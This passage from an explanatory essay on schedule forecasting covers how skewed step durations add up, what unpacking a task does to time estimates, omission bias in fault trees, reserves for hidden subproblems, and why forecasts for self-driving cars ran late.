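If the ten steps in sequence are perfectly correlated, they all take the same multiple of their medians. The total is then ten times the time of one step, so its median is exactly 10 months. The medians add up, as does every other percentile. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables* (2026) uses this property to approximate sums whose exact distribution is hard to calculate. If the five parallel steps are perfectly correlated, they all finish together, with a median of 1 month, so there is no merge bias either.

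Partial correlation falls in between. The table applies the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation to the ten steps, with the correlation measured between the logarithms of the step times:

| Correlation | Expected total | Median total | Within 10 months | More than 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 months | 15 months | 14% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 16.5 months | 12 months | 39% | 6% |
| 1 | 16.5 months | 10 months | 50% | 8% |

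When step durations are positively correlated, the sum of their medians is closer to the project's median duration, but a very late finish is also much more likely. Correlated steps are therefore a greater concern than independent ones for a planner who needs to know how late the project could finish.

An example in Jørgensen's slides seems to contradict this, because dependencies raise its median. The example has ten pieces of software to write and five supporting activities, such as administration and testing, whose hours are a percentage of the writing time. The most likely values add up to 200 hours. The simulated median is 250 hours without dependencies and 284 with them.

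But the mean also rises, from 251 to 288 hours, and correlation alone can't change the mean of a sum. The version without dependencies apparently applies the percentages to the 100 hours planned for writing, while the other applies them to the hours writing actually takes, which are usually more than 100. So the increase comes mainly from correcting an underestimate of the supporting work. Real plans can easily underestimate supporting work in this way, but that is a different mistake from adding medians.

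### If the mean is infinite

Adding means doesn't help if the steps have infinite means, because the expected total is then infinite too. For example, suppose each step follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a median of 1 month. The median total is roughly 20 months for ten independent steps and roughly 320 months for a hundred. A project with ten times as many steps takes about sixteen times as long because it has more chances to include an extremely slow step.

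Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proves that the average of independent, identically distributed Pareto variables with infinite means is more likely than a single one to exceed any given threshold. If the threshold is the median, this means the total of such step times exceeds the sum of their medians more than half the time, however many steps there are.

When step durations have finite means, averaging over many steps brings the total closer to its expected value. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews results showing that averaging can make the outcome worse when the means are infinite. It covers some Burr distributions, the family that includes the heaviest-tailed candidate Hisano and Sornette fitted to conjectures. The median total is still finite in all these cases, so a forecaster can use it for a schedule even when the expected duration is infinite.

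### Simulating the total

A forecaster who gives a calibrated median for the whole project avoids these problems. If she builds the forecast from steps instead, she needs a range for each step and a way to combine the ranges.

PERT's own formula calculates the mean of each step as

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6.

This helps only if the ranges are realistic. For the companies whose three-number estimates Jørgensen could analyse, the typical minimum was 20% below the most likely value and the typical maximum 20% above it. The formula then gives (0.8 + 4 + 1.2)/6 = 1, which is the most likely value. In another study he cites, software professionals gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, but the actual effort fell inside them only about 30% of the time.

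Past errors are a better source of ranges. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe someone who predicts a 30-minute task and knows how similar predictions turned out. Half of those tasks took less than 130% of the predicted time, and 90% took less than 200%. The median is therefore 39 minutes and the 90th percentile is 60. For a lognormal,

σ = ln(60/39)/1.28 = 0.34,

and the mean is 39 × e^(0.34²/2), or about 41 minutes.

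Jørgensen tested this approach with 19 teams at one software company. The teams that first wrote down the errors of similar past projects gave much more realistic ranges than those that estimated as usual. Two further field experiments found the same improvement.

With a distribution for each step, the forecaster can simulate the project:

1. Draw a random time for each step from its distribution. If some steps share a risk, draw that risk once and apply it to all of them.
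2. Add the times of steps in sequence. Where parallel steps must all finish before work can continue, use the longest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the totals.
4. Report the middle total as the median forecast, along with a later date, such as the 90th percentile, for anyone who needs to be fairly sure.

The simulated total still depends on the range the forecaster gives each step. Suppose the forecaster in the ten-step example gets every median right but thinks each step has a 90% chance of finishing within 2 months, when the true 90% point is 3.6 months. Her simulation will give a median total of about 11.4 months instead of 15, and the project will have less than a one in four chance of finishing within 11.4 months.

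## Does breaking a task into parts make estimates longer and better?

Breaking a task into parts usually makes people's time estimates longer. This improves accuracy if they would otherwise have allowed too little time, and reduces it if they would have allowed enough. The finding is consistent with the idea that forecasts built by listing and adding up steps run late, because an estimate can be longer than someone's first guess and still be much too short for the project.

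### Listing the parts before estimating

Unpacking means listing the parts of a task and then giving one estimate for the whole. A decomposition-based estimate is the sum of separate estimates for the parts. The segmentation effect is the finding that this sum is larger than a single estimate for the whole.

The idea behind unpacking comes from support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 to explain how people judge probabilities. According to the theory, people judge a description of an event by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which the theory calls support. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

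s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The same event can therefore seem more or less likely depending on how someone describes it. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, in *Bigger Not Better* (2015), give the example of a death from natural causes. People consider it more likely when they judge cancer, heart disease, kidney failure and other causes separately than when they give one overall estimate, because the list reminds them of causes they would have overlooked. If A consists of the parts A₁ and A₂, a later version of the theory has

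s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

If time estimates work the same way, people should give the shortest estimate when nobody mentions the parts, a longer one after listing them, and the longest total when they estimate each part separately.

In 2004, Kruger and Evans tested whether breaking a task into parts affects time estimates. They asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and had some of them first list everyone they planned to buy gifts for. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, those who made the list gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans also tested formatting a document and getting ready for a date.

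Unpacking made the predictions less biased in these experiments, but people had been allowing too little time, so anything that lengthened their estimates would have helped. Unpacking usually didn't improve the correlation between predicted and actual times, meaning the estimates were no better at distinguishing people who would take longer from those who would finish sooner.

Other tests have had mixed results. Huang (2021) had workers on Amazon's online job marketplace unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Roy, Burns and Radzevick, in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (2019), list two earlier studies that also found no effect, Byram (1997) and Jørgensen (2004). Jørgensen's study compared "top-down" estimates of whole software projects with "bottom-up" estimates built from their parts. Reviewers disagree about a 1997 study by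 Connolly and Dean. Roy and colleagues count it as one in which unpacking helped, while Wiese and colleagues count it as one in which such methods failed. None of these studies seems to be an exact replication of Kruger and Evans's experiments.

### Estimating each part separately

The clearest evidence for the segmentation effect comes from office tasks. In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, Forsyth and Burt (2006) gave 40 students six short jobs, such as delivering eight letters, phoning for a report on river conditions and putting 20 job applications in alphabetical order. Half of the students estimated the first three jobs separately and the other three as a set. The other half did the reverse. A researcher then timed all the students as they did the jobs.

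For the first three jobs, the sum of the separate estimates was 8.9 minutes too long on average, while the single estimate was 1.5 minutes too long. Those jobs took roughly 14 minutes in total, so the sum was about 60% too long. The difference for the other three jobs was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, another 40 students had jobs that took 20 to 40 minutes each, such as proofreading a 13-page report. The separate estimates again added up to more than the single estimate, this time significantly for both sets of jobs. The single estimates were too short and the separate ones were fairly accurate, so estimating the jobs separately improved the forecasts, although it had made them worse in the first experiment.

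Forsyth and Burt suspected that rounding caused the segmentation effect. In the first experiment, 73% of the estimates were multiples of five minutes. Someone who expects three jobs to take 3.5 minutes each might round each up to 5 and get 15 in total, but round the combined 10.5 minutes down to 10. In a third experiment, people marked their estimates on a time line instead of giving a number. The separate estimates still added up to more than the estimate for the combined task, so rounding probably doesn't explain the effect.

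People may also add a small safety margin to every estimate, in which case three separate estimates contain three margins. Or the effect may occur because people underestimate short tasks less often than long ones, and splitting a long task turns it into several short ones. Forsyth and Burt found this pattern when they sorted the studies in a 2005 review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie:

| Actual duration | Comparisons of estimated and actual time | Estimate too short on average |
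|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 18 | 10 |
| 2.4 to 16.8 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 1 to 55.5 days | 13 | 11 |

None of these explanations requires people to have forgotten part of the task. Roy and colleagues provide good evidence that forgetting isn't necessary, because they found a similar effect for events that had already happened. In their study, 381 people listened to a song and a news report and filled in a questionnaire, then estimated how long each part had taken and, moments later, how long the whole study had taken. The sum of the estimates for the parts was typically about 19% too long, while the estimate for the whole was about 15% too short, even though the whole also included instructions that the three parts left out.

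Roy and colleagues suggest that the first estimate acts as an anchor, a starting value that later estimates stay close to. People who heard the news report first overestimated its length, and their later estimates also tended to be longer. If unpacking works the same way, it may lengthen an estimate without adding any knowledge of the work. However, Roy and colleagues designed the study to investigate musical training, not to test anchoring.

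Byram's 1997 study is a counterexample. People who had to assemble a computer stand gave a median estimate of 60 minutes for the whole job. The median estimates for its three components were 25, 15 and 15 minutes, which add up to 55. Both totals were too short, since assembly took about 70 minutes on average.

### Which parts are on the list?

Naming the parts of a task can also make an estimate shorter. Hadjichristidis and colleagues named the parts instead of asking participants to list them. In their formatting task, 152 students estimated how long they would need to make a plain text look like a printed dictionary entry. In two versions of another task, 101 and 125 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date.

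| Task | Part named in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a text | None | 8.5 minutes |
| Formatting a text | Italics and bold | 6.2 minutes |
| Formatting a text | Special phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |
| Date, first version | None | 58 minutes |
| Date, first version | Taking off jogging clothes | 74 minutes |
| Date, first version | Putting on the chosen clothes | 49 minutes |
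| Date, second version | None | 49 minutes |
| Date, second version | Taking a shower | 65 minutes |
| Date, second version | Getting dressed | 58 minutes |

In the formatting task, mentioning a quick part lowered the estimate significantly. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that naming an unusual part narrows people's attention to it, so they judge the whole task by that part.

In the first version of the date task, the order of events seemed to matter. People who thought about undressing, at the start, gave estimates 25 minutes longer than people who thought about putting on their chosen clothes, at the end. Undressing takes only about four minutes, so it can't explain the difference. Hadjichristidis and colleagues propose that people imagine the steps after the named part in more detail than the steps before it. In a follow-up with 67 people, those who read about undressing reported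 picturing the preparations more fully.

The evidence is weaker for their claim that naming a typical part, such as taking a shower, has no effect. None of the differences in the second version of the date task were significant, but both groups with a named part gave longer estimates than the group without one. Among the women, who made up nearly four fifths of the sample, the groups with a named part averaged 86 and 79 minutes, while the group without one averaged 64. So the experiment doesn't rule out the increase that Kruger and Evans would have predicted.

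These experiments show that listing a task's parts can move an estimate in either direction. They can't show which estimates were more accurate, because none of the participants formatted a document or went on a date.

### Are the longer estimates better?

The best test of accuracy concerns money instead of time. Peetz and colleagues asked people to predict their spending and later asked what they had spent. Some participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the others listed them afterwards.

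| Predicted spending for | Prediction without a list | Prediction after a list |
|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 36% too low | 2% too low |
| A weekend | 19% too low | 49% too high |
| A vacation | 15% too low | 21% too high |
| A week (later study) | 25% too low | 1% too low |
| A single event | 6% too low | 31% too high |

Listing expenses raised predictions by at least half in every row. This nearly eliminated the error for ordinary weeks, where people had predicted far too little, but increased the error in the other three cases. Peetz and colleagues conclude that unpacking makes predictions larger but not necessarily more accurate. Listing expenses also didn't reliably help identify the big spenders, since the correlation between predicted and actual spending fell in three of the five comparisons and rose in two.

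Even the near-perfect result for the first week involved some luck. The people who made a list first happened to spend $173 on average, compared with $131 for the others. With only 64 people in the study, that gap could easily be chance. If both groups had spent the overall average of about $150, the predictions would have been 45% too low without a list and 14% too high with one. The list would still have helped, but predictions made with it would have been less accurate than the table suggests.

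In one comparison of real projects, time estimates were 10% too low on average when the project used a checklist of activities and 38% too low when it didn't. For a job that takes 100 hours, those would be estimates of 90 and 62 hours. But this doesn't seem to have been a randomised experiment, so the teams with checklists may also have been better organised or had easier work. A checklist can also improve on unpacking by including activities that caused trouble on earlier projects and that the planner wouldn't have thought of.

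In a study of software development tasks, estimates built from parts were higher on average than estimates for whole tasks, but less accurate. Before asking for more detail, a manager therefore needs to know whether the team's past estimates were too low. If they weren't, more detail may only make the new estimates too high.

### Planning backwards from the finish

People who break a project into steps usually imagine them in order, which can make it seem that each step will lead smoothly to the next. Wiese and colleagues note that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan has sometimes made their predictions more optimistic. They tested whether people would be more realistic if they started with the last step and worked back to the present.

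In all four studies, people who planned backwards predicted that they would finish later. For an imaginary school assignment, for example, they expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, compared with 3.4 days for people who planned forwards and 3.8 days for people who could plan in any order.

Only the fourth study followed real projects to completion. Participants chose a project they had to finish within two weeks, planned it and predicted when they would finish. The table shows the averages for the 125 people who had finished by the time of the follow-up, in days before the deadline:

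| Planning direction | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Forward | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Unspecified | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Backward planning had by far the smallest error, which Wiese and colleagues attribute to more realistic predictions. Later predictions account for about 60% of the improvement over forward planning. But the backward planners predicted almost the same finish as the people who planned in any order, and more than 80% of the one-day difference in error between those two groups comes from the backward planners finishing earlier. Planning backwards may have helped people get the work done, but the differences in actual finishing times weren't significant and may be due to chance.

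The study also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up without reporting that they had finished. These are censored cases, and including them would probably make the predictions look more optimistic.

Planning backwards had no clear effect on how many hours of work people predicted. Those predictions were accurate on average, since the people who finished had expected to work 17.4 hours and worked 17.3. Yet they finished about a day later than they had predicted. A more complete list of the work would not have fixed that, because they had misjudged how soon they would get the hours done.

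### Longer than a guess but shorter than the project

The segmentation effect is a difference between two estimates for the same task, so it doesn't measure lateness, which is the difference between an estimate and the actual duration.

Suppose a project will take 15 months. Its manager would have guessed 8 months for the whole, but she lists the steps, estimates each one and gets a total of 10. Breaking the project into steps has made her estimate 25% longer, so the project will run five months late instead of seven. On average, the estimates for the projects with checklists were also much closer to the truth but still 10% too low.

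The sum of the estimates can still be too short because the manager has added up medians of skewed steps, left out some of the work or forgotten that the team has other jobs. Most of the software companies Jørgensen examined already added up estimates for parts, so their forecasts include whatever extra time the segmentation effect provides.

It is an extrapolation to apply any of this to research that takes years. The tasks in these experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, and their parts were mostly familiar. There are two signs that unpacking may do less for research:

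- Wiese and colleagues cite Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (2012), as evidence that unpacking is less effective for tasks in the distant future.
- Carney (2023) reported in a conference poster that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance, like the weather. Much of the uncertainty in research is about facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether a conjecture is true.

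The spending study also shows how incomplete people's lists can be, even for the near future. In the first study by Peetz and colleagues, people listed an average of 3.8 purchases for the coming week and later reported making 3.6, but only 1.8 of the purchases they made had been on the list. The predicted totals could still be about right because people also listed things they never bought. A research team can't count on its errors cancelling, since a step it doesn't know about may take longer than everything on its list.

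## Can a forecaster allow for subproblems nobody has listed?

A forecaster can allow for unlisted subproblems by checking how much unlisted work turned up in similar projects. Judgment alone is a poor substitute, because people, even experts, tend to leave far too little room for what is missing from a list. New kinds of research may have no similar projects to check, and then a small error in the allowance can move the finish date by years.

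### Forgotten parts and undiscoverable parts

Some hidden subproblems are parts the planner knows from similar work but forgot to list, such as ethics approval for a study on human subjects. A checklist can recover these parts, especially one tailored to the company that uses it, according to InfoQ's *Software development effort estimation*.

Other subproblems can't be listed in advance, because they become visible only after someone has solved an earlier part. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a well-documented example. Physicists built it to compress a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel until fusion released more energy than the laser had delivered, a result they call ignition.

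Officials set September 2012 as the deadline for ignition. The laboratory's head, George Miller, said in 2009 that he expected ignition soon after the laser was switched on, according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*. Nobody had used a laser with even a hundredth of this one's energy, so the forecast relied on theory and computer models developed over years of lower-energy experiments, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*

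The laser reached 2 megajoules, above its design energy of 1.8, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. But a 2012 Department of Energy review found that the fuel capsules and their containers didn't perform as the models had predicted. Less of the laser's energy reached the capsules than expected, and they imploded too slowly. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* reported that researchers were still a factor of ten short of their goal when the campaign ended that September.

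One difficulty was that material from the capsule's shell mixed with the fuel and cooled it. The laboratory had estimated that it could tolerate about 0.1 micrograms of this material, but measurements indicated 3 to 4 micrograms, according to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024). Reducing the mixing became a large research problem of its own that persisted for nearly a decade. The facility first achieved ignition in December 2022, ten years late.

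Physicists already knew about mixing, but in their models a good capsule design could minimise it, according to Nuclear News' *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (2013). Adding "mixing" to a checklist would therefore have changed little. They had to fire the finished laser at real capsules to learn how much work it would take. An external panel did warn that "substantial scientific challenges" remained, so a forecaster could have seen that the plan needed more time without knowing what the time would be for.

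Many unlisted subproblems fall between those a forecaster forgot and those nobody could have found in advance. Modern Analyst describes developers who change an existing software system and keep finding more files that they need to modify. They could have found some of those files by looking harder at the start, but they may discover others only when an early change breaks something.

### A diagram with missing branches

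If a forecaster knows her list is incomplete, she can add a line for "everything else" and estimate it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The study's tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

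The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told the second group that the remaining categories probably didn't cover every possibility. They later gave the same task to professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience.

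People who saw the full tree provide the benchmark. The students among them attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. If someone removes the first three branches, "other" should therefore rise to 46.8%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Group | Number of people | Removed branches | Given to "other" | Benchmark |
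|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share to "other", and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also judged it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. This is more worrying for schedules because it suggests that leaving parts off a list lowers the total as well as the share for "other".

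The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same incomplete tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which seems too harsh. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

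Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the possible reasons for the bias. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong under which branch, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes. That trust would be fairly sensible, but if it caused the bias, the experiment would be less relevant to a planner who wrote the list herself.

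The benchmark is itself a set of estimates, and the researchers didn't compare anyone's answers with records of real breakdowns. So the experiments show that people's answers depend too much on what is on the list, but they don't show which answers were most accurate.

If a planner estimates the listed parts of a project correctly but misjudges the unlisted share as badly as the first group of students did, she allows 14% for work that makes up 46.8% of the project. The project then takes (1 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.468) = 1.6 times as long as she forecast. With the mechanics' numbers, it takes 1.4 times as long.

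### When each solution reveals more problems

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how undiscoverable parts add up. A team starts with n listed subproblems, and each one it solves reveals r new ones on average. The n listed subproblems reveal nr more, those reveal nr² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

n + nr + nr² + … = n/(1 − r).

At r = 0.5 the team ends up solving twice as many subproblems as it listed, and at r = 0.9 ten times as many. The table assumes ten listed subproblems:

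| New subproblems per solution (r) | Expected total | Expected total if r is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 |

If each subproblem takes a month and the team starts in January 2027, the expected finish is early 2031 for r = 0.8, summer 2032 for r = 0.85, and spring 2035 for r = 0.9. No team could tell from its plan which of these values applies.

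The model could also explain why projects seem almost finished for so long. Suppose r is 0.8 and the team has solved nine of its ten original subproblems. It might report that the work is 90% done, but it should expect to solve 50 subproblems in all, so it has done only 18%.

As r approaches 1, the total also becomes much less predictable. Suppose the number of new subproblems from each solution follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent random events. With ten listed subproblems and r = 0.5, the median total is 19, and the chance of more than twice the expected total of 20 is about 1%. With r = 0.9, the median is about 70, and the chance of more than twice the expected total of 100 is about 11%.

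At r = 1 the total is heavy-tailed. For a single listed subproblem, the chance that the total exceeds a large number k is about 0.8/√k, a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and an infinite mean. For any r below 1, the tail resembles this power law up to roughly 2/(1 − r)² subproblems, which is 200 at r = 0.9 and 20,000 at r = 0.99. It eventually falls exponentially, so it isn't strictly heavy, but a forecaster with records of a few dozen projects couldn't distinguish it from a heavy tail. If r is above 1, new subproblems appear faster than the team can solve them, and the project may never finish.

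Hidden subproblems can produce a heavy tail even if r is always below 1, because r can differ between projects. Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected total n/(1 − r) is greater than x when r is greater than 1 − n/x, which has probability n/x. The expected total therefore has a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so its median is 2n and its mean is infinite. This result depends on some projects having r extremely close to 1. If r never exceeded 0.9, the expected total would never exceed 10n.

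The model's assumption that new subproblems are as large as the old ones is pessimistic. If each takes half as long as the one that revealed it, the expected time at r = 0.9 is n/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times the listed work instead of ten times. The model also omits solutions that make other subproblems unnecessary.

### Where to get the size of the reserve

A forecaster can add a reserve, which is time for work she can't name. The simplest way to set its size is to use the overrun ratios of past projects. The ten weapon systems that Marshall and Meckling studied took a median of 1.5 times as long as predicted, and nine of the ten took no more than twice as long. If a forecaster's initial estimate for a similar system is four years, she could forecast a median of six years, and give eight years to anyone who needs a date that is fairly sure to be met.

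This reserve covers every cause of lateness, including optimism and adding up median estimates. A forecaster who has already corrected her estimate for those would be counting them twice if she then multiplied it by 1.5. The ratios also apply only to estimates made the same way as before. If planners start using checklists, the old ratios will probably be too high.

A forecaster who wants to correct only for omissions can add a line to the plan for unlisted parts. The fault-tree experiments give her good reason not to estimate this line by judgment. She can instead compare the first task list of each past project with the work the team ended up doing. If a share u of the final work wasn't on the first list, the total is the listed work divided by 1 − u. If a third of the final work was missing from the list, she should add half of the listed work, because adding only a third would leave the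 forecast too short.

In the model with equal subproblems, u is an estimate of r, since a project that lists 10 subproblems and ends with 50 has u = 40/50 = 0.8. An error in u therefore distorts the forecast as much as the same error in r. The method is reasonably safe for routine work, where perhaps a fifth of the tasks are unlisted, but unreliable for research in which most are unlisted.

The team can also estimate r as it works, by dividing the number of new subproblems it has found by the number it has solved. Suppose it started with ten, has solved 20 and has found 16 new ones, so six are still on the list and r seems to be 0.8. The standard error is √(0.8/20), or 0.2. If r is 0.6, the team should expect to solve 15 more subproblems. If r is 0.8, it should expect to solve 30, and if r is 1, there is no finite expected number. The team would have to solve about 320 subproblems to reduce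 the standard error to 0.05, but a project that starts with ten and has an r of 0.8 is expected to have only 50 in total.

Measuring the rate is still useful as a warning. If the list is no shorter after a year of work, the original date is almost certainly wrong, whatever the value of r. But a low rate in one stage may be a poor guide to the rate in the next. Livermore's success in building its laser was no indication of how badly the capsules would perform.

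The fourth option is to skip the list and take an outside view of the whole project, which needs no estimate of r and no separate reserve. The danger is relying on one past project that happened to go well. A large government organisation once completed a software project with an exceptionally skilled team and used that project's duration to forecast the next, fairly similar one. The new project went like a normal project and overran so badly that the organisation had to cut its scope. Using several past projects reduces this risk, but it can't help when nothing comparable exists, as was nearly the case for Livermore in 2009.

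### Can a reserve justify any date?

A sceptic can object that a reserve for unknown work lets the forecaster choose any date she likes. If the listed steps add up to five years, a reserve of 20% gives six years and a reserve of 300% gives twenty. Nobody can check either reserve against the plan, because both cover work that nobody can name.

An article in Communications of the ACM describes planners who add time for unknowns after their managers have told them not to. The managers suspect this and cut the estimates, so the planners add even more next time. The reserve left in the estimate probably depends more on how well each side bargains than on the amount of hidden work.

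A forecaster can allow for unlisted subproblems by setting a reserve based on past cases. She has to choose the rule for the reserve before seeing what date it gives, then check how it would have done on projects she didn't use to set it. For the ten weapon systems, we can leave out each one in turn and multiply its predicted time by the median ratio of actual to predicted time for the other nine, which is 1.5 in every case. None of the systems met its original date, but seven would have met the new one.

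With so few cases, this is a weak test of whether the new dates are good medians. If a rule gave each of ten projects only a 30% chance of finishing on time, at least five would still do so about 15% of the time. But the test could have shown that the reserve was useless, and an arbitrary reserve can't be defended by pointing to such a test.

The forecaster is still free to choose which past cases to use. She would multiply a schedule by 1.5 if she used the weapon systems, and by 2 if she used the software projects in Little's study, which took twice as long as estimated on average. A ten-year plan would become fifteen years or twenty, and someone who wants a particular date could pick the group that gives it. She can limit this freedom by publishing, with the forecast, which group she chose and what the other would have given.

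The objection therefore fails for projects with many close predecessors. It is much stronger for research into something nobody has done before, because choosing past cases to compare it with means judging how much hidden work there will be. A forecast for such research should give a wide range of dates, and a reserve that produces one exact year deserves little trust.

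## Why did self-driving cars arrive later than their developers forecast?

Self-driving cars probably arrived late mainly because rare situations on the road were a much larger part of the problem than early progress suggested. Developers could get a car to handle ordinary traffic within a few years, but each improvement after that took many more miles of driving than the last. Cost and maps better explain why robotaxis still ran only in certain cities in late 2026.

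### Forecasts and outcomes

"Self-driving" can refer to three different milestones:

- Driver assistance: the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over.
- Driverless service in one city: nobody in the car is responsible for driving, but the car works only within a limited area.
- Driverless anywhere: the car can drive wherever a human could.

Drivers could already buy assistance systems in the mid-2010s. The best-known forecasts from 2012 to 2019 were about cars without drivers:

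| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Public driverless rides near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford | Large driverless ride-hailing fleet | 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed its partner Argo AI in 2022 |
| Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Humans still drove most rides in 2026 |
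| General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco in 2022, funding ended in 2024 |
| Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | 2018 | About 2022 | About 57,000 rides a day in early 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | About 1,500 registered in Texas in late 2026 |

The first driverless service in one city arrived a few years later than forecast. Brin had forecast five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, took eight, opening driverless rides to the public in October 2020. That is an overrun ratio of 1.6, close to the median of 1.5 for the weapon systems that Marshall and Meckling studied. General Motors took slightly more than twice as long as it had forecast.

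The forecasts of large fleets missed by far more. Ford's forecast is a censored case because the company gave up before it had a service. People also tend to remember forecasts that failed badly, so the table can't show how late a typical one was.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). By the end of June, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas, by Waymo's own count. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, about 51,000 a day.

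Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and later removed most of them. By September 2026 the fleet had passed one million miles without monitors, according to *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) from Teslarati, a Tesla-focused news site. In November the service ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida and still operated under supervision in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). That month Texas had 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars on its register of automated vehicles, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

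The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a driverless car service called Apollo Go in China and abroad. In August, Baidu (2026) reported that the service had driven over 240 million driverless kilometres (about 150 million miles) and operated in 28 cities. According to *Baidu Aktie* (2026), it was active in 30 cities by October and had driven about 34 million driverless kilometres in the third quarter. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, while Waymo has reported more than 4 million a week.

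None of these companies offers a car that is driverless anywhere.

### Many rare situations

Engineers use the term "edge case" for a situation that a self-driving car isn't prepared for. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines edge cases as situations that are missing from the car's training data or too rare in it. He compares them to lottery prizes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A million lottery tickets probably won't include a grand prize, so someone who learned about lotteries only from those tickets would miss the most important outcome.

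An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around.

Each of these situations is very unlikely on any given trip, but there are so many of them that a car regularly meets one or another. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

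| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of types met in a billion test miles | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises once engineers have fixed those types | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

A billion miles of testing makes the first car safe but hardly improves the safety of the second. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) gives this as the reason that driving the cars and fixing the failures that occur may never make them acceptably safe.

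A developer could tell these two cars apart by how often the same type of surprise recurred, but early in testing there were too few surprises to do so. After 30 surprises, there is a 99% chance that the first car has encountered some type more than once, but only a 0.4% chance that the second has. Reaching 30 surprises takes about 30 million miles, and Google's cars drove themselves only about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

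### A hundred times the miles for a tenfold gain

In Koopman's example, every type of surprise is equally common, but in real traffic some situations are much more common than others, so a car encounters the common ones first and progress slows afterwards.

Suppose a car meets one situation per mile, and the r-th most common type of situation makes up a share c/r² of the total. For the shares to add up to 1, c must be 6/π², or about 0.61. The most common type then makes up 61% of situations, the second most common 15% and the hundredth 0.006%. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each type as soon as a car meets it.

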